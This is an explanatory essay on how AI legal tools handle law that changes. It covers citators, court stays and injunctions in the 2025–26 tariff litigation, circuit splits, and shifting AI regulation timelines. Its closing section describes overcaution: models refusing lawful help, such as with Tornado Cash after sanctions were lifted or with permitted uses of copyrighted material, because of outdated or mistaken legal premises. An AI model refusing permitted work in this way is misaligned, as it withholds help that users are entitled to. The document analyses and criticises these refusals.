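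*Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) describes a more cautious tool for defence lawyers, which omits a general search of case law because the team could not tell which decisions were still good law. The tool instead searches earlier briefs and internal guidance, including alerts about overturned cases.

Several companies have built AI citators. Legal Tech Monitor (2024) reports that Paxton claimed 94 percent accuracy, without human editors, on 2,400 examples from the CaseHOLD dataset. But Demir and Canbaz point out that those examples are single sentences, so the test doesn't measure whether the citator can find the right sentence in a long opinion or decide whether the court had the authority to overrule. Midpage says its citator is about as accurate as Shepard's and KeyCite, and LawNext (2025) reported that Vanderbilt Law School would review it independently. Filevine launched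 another in September 2026. According to Legal Tech Monitor (2026), its product manager cited Hellyer's study to show that the established services disagree. They do, but that doesn't show whether Filevine's citator is better.

Vals AI (2025) independently tested whole research tools, scoring whether their answers cited relevant and valid sources. LawNext (2025) reports that the legal tools averaged 76 percent and ChatGPT 70 percent. Because the score combines relevance with validity, it doesn't show how often either kind of tool cited law that was no longer valid.

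A tool that does have citator signals can either drop every red-flagged case before it reaches the model or pass the flag on with the case. Dropping cases is simpler, but a lawyer can't correct a wrong flag on a case they never see. This filter would remove *Booth*, the best precedent available to a defendant whose jury heard the victim's family ask for a death sentence.

Dropping cases also leaves gaps, which models handle badly. Demir gave models passages from court opinions and asked which of several holdings the court had cited. In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, the right holding was missing, so the correct answer was "none of these". Six ordinary language models chose a wrong holding in 38 to 86 percent of those questions. Accepting the best model's answer only when a second, differently designed model agreed halved its wrong citations but left more cases for a person to check.

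Passing the flag to the model works only if the model gets more than the flag's colour. For *Booth*, it would need the label "overruled in part", the name *Payne* and the passage stating which ban the Court removed.

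## Laws under challenge and courts that disagree

Courts can also stop the government from applying a law without changing its text, sometimes for everyone and sometimes only for certain people. In 2025 President Trump imposed tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 statute. The relevant text did not change during the litigation that followed, so a statute database would have shown it as in force throughout. An importer also needed to know whether a court had ruled against the tariffs, whether that ruling had taken effect, and whom it protected.

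### What a court order does to a rule

| Term | Meaning | What happens to the rule | For whom, and where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injunction | an order to do something or stop doing it | the text survives, but officials may not enforce it | normally the people who sued, wherever they are |
| Stay | an order that suspends a ruling or, less often, a rule | staying an injunction lets officials enforce the rule again | everyone the suspended ruling protected |
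| Vacatur | a decision that sets aside an agency's rule or another court's judgment | an agency's rule loses its legal effect | in long-standing practice everyone, nationwide, though some lawyers dispute this |
| Pending appeal | a party has asked a higher court to review a ruling | nothing, unless a court also grants a stay | nobody, until then |
| Circuit split | federal appeals courts read the same law differently | it has different meanings in different places | depends on which region's courts hear the case |

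A headline such as "Court stays tariff ruling" is easy to misread. It means the tariffs continue, because the court has suspended the ruling against them.

The regions in the last row are the circuits. The United States has twelve regional federal appeals courts and a thirteenth, the Federal Circuit, which hears appeals on certain subjects, including customs, from the whole country.

### Whom an injunction protects

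In January 2025 the president ordered agencies to stop recognising the citizenship of some children born in the United States, depending on their parents' immigration status. Three trial courts barred the government from applying the order to anyone. In *Trump v. CASA, Inc.* (2025), the Supreme Court held 6–3 that such universal injunctions probably exceed the power Congress gave federal courts in 1789. It narrowed the injunctions to what the plaintiffs needed for complete relief, but did not decide whether the president's order was lawful.

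The limit is on whom an injunction protects. A plaintiff who wins one in Maryland is still protected in Texas, but a neighbour who did not sue is protected in neither state. Other people can still benefit incidentally. In the Court's example, a resident sues over loud music. If the judge orders the music turned off, everyone on the street benefits, but only the resident who sued can go back to court if the music starts again.

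A chatbot that answers "a court has blocked this order" may therefore be right for one user and wrong for another. It has to ask whether the user is a plaintiff or belongs to a group that a court order covers. The Congressional Research Service notes in *Trump v. CASA, Inc. and Nationwide Injunctions During the Second Trump Administration* that the decision left open several routes to wider relief. One is the class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of many. Another may be vacatur, in which a judge sets aside an agency's rule for everyone. The Court expressly did not decide whether judges can do this.

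A trial court's opinion, as opposed to its order, binds hardly anyone. The Court pointed out that if a judge in Alaska holds a criminal statute unconstitutional, prosecutors can still use it in Maryland. Even other judges in Alaska may disagree.

### Whether the law is still there

Mitchell (2018), in *The Writ-of-Erasure Fallacy*, argues that it is a mistake to say a court "struck down" a statute, as lawyers and journalists commonly do, because "the federal judiciary has no authority to alter or annul a statute". A court can decline to enforce a statute and forbid officials to enforce it, but the statute remains law until the legislature repeals it. A later court may overrule the decision that blocked it.

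A law that courts have blocked can become enforceable again, as happened in Arizona. Courts blocked the state's 1864 ban on most abortions in 1973, but the legislature did not repeal it. After the US Supreme Court overruled *Roe v. Wade* in 2022, Arizona's supreme court held in April 2024 that the state could enforce the old ban, and the legislature then quickly repealed it. A model that had learned only about the 1973 decision would have wrongly treated the ban as unenforceable after the 2024 ruling.

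The main reply concerns agency rules rather than statutes. In *The Truth of Erasure*, an article summarised on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, Ohio's solicitor general and two colleagues argue that erasure is the right remedy for unlawful agency action because courts have long vacated such rules. A critic on Notice & Comment, an administrative law blog, thinks this position is the least likely of the competing ones to be correct and says it relies heavily on one part of Mitchell's own article. So the two sides disagree less about statutes than you would expect from the titles. An AI system would be safest recording what the court ordered and avoiding the phrase "struck down".

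The difference matters most to someone who acts while an injunction is in place. Suppose a court blocks a law in March, in April a company does something the law forbids, and in June a higher court lifts the injunction. Can the state punish the company for what it did in April?

In *Edgar v. MITE Corp.* (1982), the Supreme Court left open whether a state can later penalize someone for breaking a law while an injunction blocked its enforcement. A company had made a takeover offer while an injunction kept Illinois from enforcing its takeover law. Justice Stevens thought a federal judge had no power to grant immunity from later penalties. Justice Marshall thought the injunction should protect the company permanently, since otherwise few people would dare to rely on one. The Court didn't have to decide the question because it held the Illinois law unconstitutional.

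A 2021 Texas law, which Mitchell helped to write, reflects the harsher view. It lets private people sue over abortions after about six weeks of pregnancy, and defendants cannot rely on a court decision that a later court has overruled. When a federal judge blocked the law that October, some clinics still turned patients away because they feared later lawsuits. An appeals court suspended the injunction two days later. Telling a user in that position that "the state can't enforce this law at the moment" is accurate, but the answer should add that the user might face penalties for what they do now if the injunction is lifted.

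### The tariffs, date by date

IEEPA lets the president "regulate" imports in a national emergency. In February 2025 the president used it to order duties of 25 percent on most goods from Canada and Mexico and 10 percent on most goods from China. In April he used it to order duties of at least 10 percent on goods from nearly every country. Five small businesses and twelve states sued in the Court of International Trade. On 22 April the court refused to block the duties temporarily because it saw no immediate irreparable harm, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *V.O.S. Selections, Inc. v. Trump*.

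The table gives a correct answer, at each stage, for an importer with a taxed shipment arriving that day.

| Date | What happened | Do I owe the duty? |
|---|---|---|
| before 28 May 2025 | the lawsuits were under way | Yes, but courts are considering whether it is lawful. |
| 28 May | the trade court held the tariffs unlawful and gave the government ten days to carry out its injunction | For now, yes. Collection is due to stop within ten days, but the government has appealed. |
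| 29 May | the Federal Circuit temporarily suspended that judgment | Yes, while it considers a longer stay. |
| 10 June | it extended the stay for the whole appeal | Yes, probably for months. |
| 29 August | it held the tariffs unlawful too, but delayed the effect of its decision | Yes. Two levels of court have ruled against the duty, so protect your claim to a refund. |
| 20 February 2026 | the Supreme Court held that IEEPA authorises no tariffs | The duty is unlawful, but customs has not yet stopped collecting it. |
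| 24 February | customs stopped collecting it | No. |
| 4 March | the trade court ordered customs to recalculate earlier bills | No, and you may be due money back on earlier shipments. |

For almost nine months, importers had to pay the tariffs even though the courts that had ruled on them had found them unlawful. In July, a model relying only on the headlines of 28 May would have told importers to stop paying, while one given evidence that customs was still collecting the tariffs might have told them the tariffs were lawful. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Court of International Trade (CIT) Judgment* (2025) handled this well by naming the ruling, telling importers that the appeals court had temporarily stayed it, and promising further guidance.

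A second case could have confused a model further. On 29 May, a trial judge in Washington, DC, also held the tariffs unlawful. But as the law firm Baker McKenzie explained, the judge's injunction covered only the two importers who had sued, and the judge suspended it for 14 days so the government could appeal.

In August, the Federal Circuit held by seven votes to four in *V.O.S. Selections, Inc. v. Trump* (2025) that the tariffs were unlawful. But it vacated the injunction, because the Supreme Court had decided *CASA* in the meantime, and told the trade court to reconsider whom to protect. The Federal Circuit also withheld its mandate, the formal order that puts an appeal decision into effect, until 14 October or, if anyone asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, until that court had finished with it. The government asked on 3 September, and the Supreme Court agreed on 9 September, according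 to Squire Patton Boggs' *Supreme Court to Take Up Tariff Case on Expedited Timeline*.

The majority did not decide whether IEEPA might allow some smaller tariff, though four of its seven judges wrote separately that IEEPA allowed none. The correct answer to that question was "unsettled" in the autumn of 2025 and has been "no" since *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). In that decision, the Supreme Court also threw out the Washington judge's ruling because the case belonged in the trade court, even though the judge had read the statute the same way the Supreme Court did.

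U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Ending Collection of International Emergency Economic Powers Act Duties* (2026) explains that customs ended collection only for goods entered from 24 February. For earlier goods, International Trade Insights' *IEEPA duties* reports that the trade court's order of 4 March covered shipments that customs had not yet liquidated (liquidation is the step in which customs fixes the final bill) and those whose liquidation was not yet final. The order did not cover an importer who had heard in 2025 only that the duty was payable and had let a bill become final.

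The correct answer about a shipment therefore depends on both when the goods arrived and when the question is asked. If asked in July 2025 about goods that arrived that month, a model should have answered that the duty was payable and under challenge. If asked about the same goods in March 2026, it should have answered that the president never had the power to impose the duty. A filter on the date of the events can't distinguish these questions, because the goods arrived on the same date in both.

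The president soon imposed new tariffs under another statute, Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974. The trade court blocked them only for certain parties, including the state of Washington and the spice company Burlap and Barrel, so a competing spice importer still owed the duty. McGuireWoods (2026) reports that the Federal Circuit stayed those injunctions on 11 June 2026, which let the government collect the duty from those parties too during the appeal.

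### When the answer depends on the place

Tariff cases belong in the trade court, and appeals from it go to the Federal Circuit. Appeals on most other federal questions go to regional courts, which can disagree for decades. For example, the Americans with Disabilities Act forbids discrimination in "places of public accommodation", such as shops and cinemas, and the regional courts disagree about whether that includes a business that exists only online.

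In 2012, two federal judges disagreed about whether the Americans with Disabilities Act covers Netflix's streaming service. In June, a judge in Massachusetts let deaf viewers sue Netflix for streaming films without captions. The First Circuit, which covers Massachusetts, had held in 1994 that the act is not limited to physical premises. In July, a judge in California held that the act did not cover the service because the Ninth Circuit requires a connection to an actual place. The Ninth Circuit later agreed. In 2019, the Ninth Circuit let a blind customer sue Domino's over its website because the website sold pizza from physical restaurants. The Supreme Court declined to hear Domino's appeal, which left the split in place.

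A chatbot should give different answers to a shop owner in Boston and one in San Francisco who ask whether the act covers their online-only shops. If the appeals court for an owner's region has not ruled, the chatbot should say that the question is open. The owner's address may not be enough to determine the answer, because a customer in Boston might be able to sue the San Francisco shop in Massachusetts. The chatbot should also ask where the customers are and mention that state law may impose its own duties.

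### A record for each rule

An operator could keep a short record for every rule under challenge and give it to the model with the text. For the tariffs of April 2025, it might have looked like this on 1 October:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Text | Executive Order 14257, as amended: at least 10 percent on most imports |
| Status | unlawful according to the appeals court, but customs still collects the duty |
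| Court | Federal Circuit, 29 August 2025, mandate withheld |
| Parties covered | no importer is exempt at present |
| Territory | whole United States |
| Date checked | 1 October 2025 |
| Next event | Supreme Court hearing, 5 November 2025 |

The status has two parts because, for months, the challenged measures had been held unlawful but were still being applied. The record lists the next event so that the operator knows when the record may go out of date. A fixed schedule would work poorly, since the trade court's judgment of 28 May was stayed a day later. The operator should add an entry for each new order and keep the old entries, so that the system can reconstruct what an importer could have known in July. For a circuit split, the operator needs one entry per circuit, including the circuits that have not ruled.

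Somebody has to read the orders to fill this in. A program that searched the August decision for the word "vacate" might conclude that the court had vacated the tariffs, when it had vacated the injunction against them.

### Ways of answering

When the law is unsettled, a system can report the majority view, predict the outcome, present both sides or advise the cautious course.

The majority view is useful to someone whose own circuit has not ruled, because judges there will look at what the other circuits did. It can mislead someone whose circuit has ruled. For example, a federal trial judge in Boston has to follow the First Circuit even if every other circuit disagrees.

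Predicting how a court will rule helps people plan. Suppose an importer who paid $10,000 in tariffs in September 2025 thought there was a 60 percent chance that the Supreme Court would reject the tariffs, and an 80 percent chance of a refund if it did. The refund claim was then worth 0.6 × 0.8 × $10,000 = $4,800 on average, so it made sense to pay a lawyer $500 to protect it. But the prediction was no reason to stop paying the duty. A model that predicts a ruling should give a probability and state separately what the law requires today.

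Both sides of the argument matter to a lawyer or to a business deciding whether to sue. Section 122 allows tariffs against a "balance-of-payments deficit". According to the Federal Circuit (2026), the government argued on appeal that any economically reasonable way of measuring such a deficit is acceptable. A majority of the trade court had disagreed. An importer who only wants to know whether to pay the tariff this week doesn't need to read about that debate first.

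The cautious course is to obey the stricter reading of the law and keep the right to object. This works best when the cost is small or recoverable, as with a customs duty that the government may refund. An online business in San Francisco can't recover the cost of captions, so it might reasonably decide not to follow the stricter reading. Caution can also lead people to give up rights they already have. For example, a parent protected by an injunction could wrongly conclude from a cautious answer that applying for a child's passport was pointless.

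For most people who ask for advice, the best answer probably combines these. It starts with what they must do today, then explains that the rule is under challenge and when the next decision is due, and ends with how they can protect themselves in the meantime.

An agent that fills in a customs form has less choice, because the form takes only one amount. Entering its own prediction would mean disobeying an order that still applied. It should follow the orders that currently bind its user and prefer steps it can undo. It should also note the doubt where a person will see it and check again after the next legal development. If two courts' orders conflict, or the step is irreversible, it should stop and ask. Someone has to set these defaults before the agent starts work, and when the law is disputed, setting them is as much a policy decision as a software one.

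### What tests of models cover

Three recent studies test parts of this problem, though none focuses on stays or circuit splits. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) comes closest to testing real legal disagreement. It uses 15 questions from appeal cases in the United States, Ireland, and England and Wales, all with a dissent, on the theory that competent judges disagreed about them. Models act as judges and receive different arguments, to test how easily they are persuaded. This matters for predictions because a user who describes only one side of a dispute might get a forecast that favours that side.

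*Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) examines which country's rules a model assumes when the user doesn't name a country. The language of the question influences the model's guess, which can be wrong even when the answer is fluent. A model that can get the country wrong is unlikely to identify the right circuit without being told. The paper also cites Bignotti and Camassa, who found that GPT-4 can favour particular constitutional interpretations in complex cases when it should reflect the range of views.

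*CrossLex* (2026) has 6,149 expert-checked questions in fields such as contract, family and labour law, each with a jurisdiction and an answer key. An answer key is harder to write for a question where the right response is "it depends on what the appeals court does next" than for one about settled law.

The tariff case can avoid this problem because its history is now known. A researcher could ask a model the importer's question once for each of the eight stages in the table, giving it only the documents available on that date. The test would need to cover lawfulness and refunds as well as payment. Otherwise a model that always answered "yes, pay" would be right about what customs demanded at six of the eight stages.

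## What models get wrong about AI regulation

The texts that regulate AI keep changing, often before they have applied to anyone, whereas the statute in the tariff dispute stayed the same while the courts argued over it. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the main federal order on AI. In May 2026 Colorado replaced its AI statute less than seven weeks before it was due to start. In July 2026 the EU postponed the central duties of its AI Act six days before they were due to apply. A model trained on text from a few months earlier can easily give wrong dates, describe duties that no longer exist or miss new ones.

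### What happened to the laws

A model that has learned that Executive Order 14110 was revoked could wrongly conclude that the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance from the US standards agency NIST, was revoked too. President Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023. It required developers to report safety tests for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recounts. The framework is older than the order and remains in effect, according to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026).

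Congress has passed no general AI statute. National policy comes mainly from executive orders, according to Lattof (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence*, a brief for Colorado's legislature. A December 2025 order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but Baker McKenzie noted that the order itself did not cancel any state duties. According to "The strongest AI bills yet" (Transformer, December 2026), members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on the most advanced AI by 4 December 2026: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. None of these is law, but American bills usually have "Act" in their names from the start, so a model cannot tell from the name whether Congress has passed them.

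In September 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill on safety testing for the largest models. A narrower law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents.

Colorado's AI Act, SB 24-205, became law in May 2024. It was due to take effect in February 2026, but the legislature delayed it to 30 June 2026 (Lowenstein Sandler). On 14 May 2026 the governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189, so the 2024 act never took effect. SB 26-189 drops several duties, including a general duty of care to avoid algorithmic discrimination, according to Ropes & Gray (2026). The new law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026).

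The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but in EU law an act can be in force before most of its duties apply. On 27 July 2026, an amending act, the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed some of the dates when the duties start to apply. The table combines the amendments in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) with the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act*.

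| Rules | Applied from, in the 2024 text | Apply from now |
|---|---|---|
| First eight bans | 2 February 2025 | unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT | 2 August 2025 | unchanged |
| Fines for providers of those models | 2 August 2026 | unchanged |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
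| Bans on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | no such rule | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher ("The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...", The Next Web, August 2026).

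### Why models struggle with these changes

People write about a proposal for as long as it is pending, and much of what they write describes rules that the final law does not contain. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, three years before the final text appeared, and negotiators added the chapter on general-purpose models in between. All the commentary on SB 1047 concerns a bill that never became law.

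Drafts can also come from the same official source as the law. The European Parliament (2026) adopted amendments to the Omnibus on 26 March that do not match the final act, then replaced them on 16 June with a text that does.

A postponement leaves many copies of the old date behind, even in the official text. The first recital of the Omnibus (recitals are the introductory paragraphs that give an act's reasons) still gives 2 August 2027 as the date by which all the AI Act's rules apply. The new dates are much further down, in the amendment to Article 113. Retrieval software that splits the Omnibus into passages could give a model the recital without the amendment.

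Official summaries can contain mistakes too. The European Parliament's timeline, updated in October 2026, gives 29 May as the day the Parliament and the Council adopted the Omnibus. This can't be right, since the Parliament adopted its position on 16 June. Garrigues, a law firm, dates the Council's adoption to 29 June.

Changed terms and reused names can both mislead models. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* shows that Colorado's old law regulated "high-risk AI systems" that were a "substantial factor" in a decision, while the new one covers "automated decision-making technology" that "materially influences" it. A search for the old terms could miss the new statute. Ropes & Gray calls the replacement "a new Colorado AI Act", so "Colorado AI Act" can now mean either law. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) describes the replacement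 bill as repealing significant portions of the old act and delaying its start. A model trained on that page might conclude that the rest of the 2024 act will apply from January 2027.

The EU's "Digital Omnibus" is just as easy to get wrong. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that the AI part became law separately, while the package's changes to data protection and cybersecurity rules were still being negotiated.

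Even recent training text can be out of date. _What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?_ (November 2026) still gives the Colorado AI Act as an example of a law against algorithmic discrimination in hiring, six months after the act was repealed.

### Two training cutoffs compared

The table below shows the likely answers of two models without search, one with a training cutoff at the end of December 2024 and one at the end of January 2026. It is an illustration based on what had happened by each date, not a record of real answers. It also ignores the fact that training data contains less about the last months before a cutoff.

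| Question | Cutoff December 2024 | Cutoff January 2026 | True on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Executive Order 14110 in force? | yes | no, revoked in January 2025 | no |
| When do the EU's rules for recruitment software start? | August 2026 | August 2026, though the Commission has proposed a delay | December 2027 |
| How many practices does the EU act ban? | eight, from February 2025 | eight | ten |
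| Can the Commission fine providers of general-purpose models? | from August 2026 | from August 2026 | yes |
| When does Colorado's 2024 act start? | February 2026 | 30 June 2026 | never; its replacement is due on 1 January 2027 |
| Does California have a law on frontier AI safety? | no, the governor vetoed SB 1047 | yes, SB 53 | yes, SB 53 |
| Has Congress passed a general AI statute? | no | no | no, though three major proposals are public |

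The later model gets the American order and the Californian law right but would still be wrong about Colorado and recruitment software. Both models have the correct date for the Commission's fines and need only today's date to give the right answer, which an operator can supply with one line in the system prompt. The same line could make the Colorado answer worse, because a model told that it is December 2026 may conclude that the 2024 act has been in effect since June.

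### What tests have found

In at least one documented case, a model made the first error in the table. In *L-MARS*, Yuan and Wang (2025) gave the model four possible answers about the status of Executive Order 14110. Without search, it answered that the order remained in full effect. When told to reason step by step, it cited the rule that executive orders do not expire automatically and chose the same wrong answer. With search, it found that the order had been revoked.

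That was one of 50 questions about recent American law, in areas from tax to immigration. GPT-5.4-mini answered 42 of them correctly without search and 45 or 46 with it. A gap of three or four questions is too small to show much about search in general, and the score is even weaker evidence of how well models know AI law.

*Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold, 2026) is the largest recent test of AI systems on the EU AI Act. It covered eight systems, five built for regulatory work and three assembled from general-purpose tools, and each was asked 110 open-ended questions. An expert wrote up to five criteria for the answer to each question, such as naming a certain condition or exception, and GPT-5.4 judged whether the systems' answers met them. A human reviewer checked 50 of these judgments and agreed with all of them.

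The share of answers that met every criterion ranged from 63 to 90 percent. GPT-5.5 reached 89 percent with either web search or simple retrieval. Only two of the five specialised systems beat all three general-purpose ones on the overall score, which also counts citations, brevity, tone and speed. Nearly every answer from every system sounded professional, so a user could not have identified the weaker systems by their tone.

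Some errors were substantive. One system said that a company had to keep logs for at least six months, but that duty covers only high-risk systems, and the company's use was not high-risk. Other errors were debatable. The two questions with the most failures were about whether software for certain narrow tasks within an Annex III use is high-risk. The answer key accepts only a clear "no", so most systems failed with answers such as "not necessarily". But the act makes such software high-risk if it profiles people, so the cautious answer seems better.

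One failure may come from old drafts of the act and the commentary on them. When systems were asked which risk categories the act contains, they were faulted in 33 of 48 judgments for using the term "limited risk" without explaining that the act doesn't define it. The European Parliament's timeline uses that term for a category in the 2021 proposal, but summaries of the final act often use it too, so the draft is not the only possible source.

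This test can't show how often the systems state outdated law, because its answer key reflects the law of 1 May 2026 and leaves out the Omnibus. The Omnibus was in force by the time testing ended in about mid-August. The instructions to the general-purpose systems did not mention the May date, so a system that found and applied the new law could have lost points.

The answer key for one benchmark question is already out of date. The question concerns an industrial robot with built-in AI that slows the robot near workers. The key requires citations to Article 43, on conformity assessment, and Article 71, on the EU database. The Omnibus has since moved machinery to a different part of Annex I, so neither article now applies to such a robot. Virgolin and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark needs routine updates.

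*AIReg-Bench* (2025) tests a different skill, judging whether invented technical documents comply with the AI Act. Of the ten models tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro did best. Its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.856 with legal experts' ratings, where 1 would mean the same order. A model can do this well without knowing when the Act's requirements start to apply. None of these studies measures how often models give outdated answers about AI regulation.

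### Relying on a model for compliance

A model that relies on an outdated start date can be wrong about whether a duty applies. Suppose a company first sells a recruitment tool to private employers on 1 March 2027 and never significantly changes its design. The AI Act largely exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the rules for them start. The tool qualifies because those rules now start on 2 December 2027, but the old date, 2 August 2026, would wrongly rule it out. The exemption also covers later copies of the same tool. A company relying on the outdated answer might pay for an assessment it doesn't need, or delay the launch until it had one.

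The more dangerous mistake is believing that the whole act has been delayed. Clancy (2026) reported in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that, from August, banks still had to tell customers when they were dealing with a chatbot. The provider of an image generator launched in 2025 had to mark its output by 2 December 2026, and the new bans started the same day.

A firm can reduce this risk by having the model answer separately whether the rule is law and when it starts to apply to the particular system. The answer should cite the provision that sets the date, here Article 113 as amended by Regulation 2026/1744, and a person should check it against the official text. In *Evaluating GenAI for automated EU AI Act compliance against human experts* (Cappelli et al., 2026), experts who reviewed one AI compliance tool found it useful for preparing an audit but weaker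 on highly technical questions and on questions involving several laws. The question about the robot involves several laws because its answer depends on both the AI Act and the machinery rules.

### Using a model to draft law

An outdated answer can end up in a new law. If a legislator in another state asks a model for a bill based on the Colorado AI Act, the model will probably draw on the 2024 version, which has had two more years of commentary than the later version. The draft could copy duties that Colorado abandoned before they applied. The legislator may still prefer those duties, but should know that Colorado dropped them.

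Amendments are even more likely to go wrong when the law changes. An instruction to change point 1 in Section A of the AI Act's Annex I would now refer to a point that the Omnibus has deleted.

*AI for Statutory Simplification* (2025) notes that governments and companies are adopting AI for regulatory reform, though hardly anyone has systematically evaluated how well it reads whole legal codes.

Explaining existing law to the public is an easier task. Austria's telecoms regulator, RTR, has an *AI Act Chatbot* that uses retrieval to answer questions about the act in German. RTR describes the answers as initial assistance without legal consequences, but that disclaimer won't help a company that misses the December deadline because the chatbot's stored copy of the act is out of date.

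## Refusals based on laws that have since changed

A model can act on outdated law by refusing to help, even if it never states the law. Tornado Cash is a program that mixes cryptocurrency from many people so that outsiders can't easily trace who paid whom. The US government imposed sanctions on it in 2022 and lifted them in 2025. A model trained between those dates might still refuse to help an American use it to make a private donation. If the model gives no reason, the user can't look up the rule and find out that it has changed.

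### How a legal rule gets into a refusal

Developers start with a written policy. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*, from May 2024, included a rule that the model "should not promote, facilitate, or engage in illegal activity". In one of its examples, a user asks for tips on getting away with shoplifting, and the ideal response is "I can't help with that." Anthropic's counterpart is *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026).

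People or other models then write and grade many more responses in line with the policy. The developer fine-tunes the model to imitate the good ones and uses reinforcement learning to make high-scoring responses more likely. According to Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (*Scaling Laws*, 2026), Anthropic uses its constitution in both kinds of training.

Some of this training aims to reduce needless refusals. In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026), one model scores how helpful a response to a harmless prompt is, a second checks whether the response is a refusal, and the average of the two is the reward. The method requires prompts that are already labeled harmless or harmful. If a question about Tornado Cash was labeled harmful in 2023, this training would not correct the label in 2026.

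The reasoning behind that sorting has two premises:

1. The model should not help with illegal activity.
2. Using Tornado Cash is illegal.

The first is in the written policy. The second is an assumption about the law on a particular day, and a training example with just a question and a refusal doesn't record it. The model learns to refuse without learning that the refusal depends on a sanctions list.

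A refusal can also rest on an unstated premise about the law that was never true. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes a question in French about using gaps in intellectual property law to justify using copyrighted material without penalty. The model declined to encourage "illegal practices" and advised asking for permission. But a use that falls in a real gap in the law isn't illegal, and French law allows some uses, such as short quotations and parody, without permission.

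OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that trained behaviour can differ from the written policy because training may lag behind policy updates and can't cover every situation, and because models sometimes generalise from it in unintended ways. A change in the law may take even longer to reach the model, because the policy stays the same. When a government lifts a sanction, for example, a rule against illegal activity keeps its wording, so no edit prompts anyone to review the old training examples.

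### Illegality, harm and company policy

A developer may want a model to refuse because the user's plan is illegal, because it would probably hurt someone, or because the company doesn't want its product used that way. Only a refusal based on illegality should change automatically when the law does. Fake nude images of a classmate hurt her whether or not a law forbids them, and a company can decline to offer erotic fiction in a country where it is legal.

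*Claude's new constitution* partly separates these grounds by listing ethical behaviour, which includes avoiding harm, apart from compliance with Anthropic's more specific guidelines. OpenAI's documents show that a company can also change its policy on its own initiative. The February 2025 version of its Model Spec, quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, bars the assistant from engaging in illegal activity itself, by producing illegal content or taking illegal actions. The rule no longer includes the words "promote" and "facilitate". OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) presented the update as a commitment to intellectual freedom "without arbitrary restrictions".

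The policy changed again in October 2026, when OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* reorganised the document around five values, including minimising harm. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the stated purpose of the top-level rules now puts more emphasis on violations of applicable laws, and considers this a change for the worse.

"It's illegal" often means either that the conduct in question is illegal or that explaining it is. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a commentary on the 2024 version, objected that explaining in general terms how to do something illegal is usually protected speech in the United States. A model that refused to explain Tornado Cash in 2023 was therefore mostly following a company policy against assisting with illegal conduct, rather than avoiding an illegal act of its own. The company can keep that policy indefinitely,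 but current law determines which conduct it covers.

### Tornado Cash

The US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash on 8 August 2022, stating that people had used it to launder more than $7 billion since 2019. Americans could no longer send money through it. In September, the Treasury's sanctions office clarified that Americans could still copy the program's code, publish it and teach others about it. So a model that refused to explain the code because of the sanctions was wrong even while they were in force.

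In November 2024, a federal appeals court held that the program's unchangeable code was not "property" that the Treasury could sanction under the statute it had used. The Treasury lifted the sanctions on 21 March 2025.

A model relying on outdated law would tell the donor, "I can't help with that because Tornado Cash is under US sanctions." It should instead say that the sanctions ended in March 2025, so using the program for a lawful donation no longer violates them, though other rules on money transfers and taxes still apply. If the user says the coins are stolen, the model should still refuse, because laundering was a crime both before and after the sanctions ended.

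### Psilocybin

Federal law prohibits growing mushrooms that contain the drug psilocybin. In November 2022, Colorado voters approved a measure that lets adults 21 and over grow them at home for personal use, though not sell them. In 2020, Oregon voters had approved supervised psilocybin sessions at licensed centres, but not home growing.

If a Colorado resident asks about home growing, the outdated response is to refuse and say that it is illegal everywhere in the United States. A correct answer explains that state law allows it within limits but that it is still a federal crime. To decide whether the model should also give growing instructions, the developer needs a policy for conduct that is lawful under one set of rules and criminal under another. The model also needs to know which state the user is in.

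Permissive answers can also become outdated, as happened in Oregon. From February 2021, the maximum penalty there for possessing a small amount of an illegal drug was a $100 fine. The legislature made possession a crime again from 1 September 2024. A user who relies on a model's outdated answer that they risk only a fine could be arrested.

### Abortion

The US Supreme Court ended the federal constitutional right to abortion on 24 June 2022, in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*. Since then, the legality of abortion has depended on the state, and several states have changed their rules more than once.

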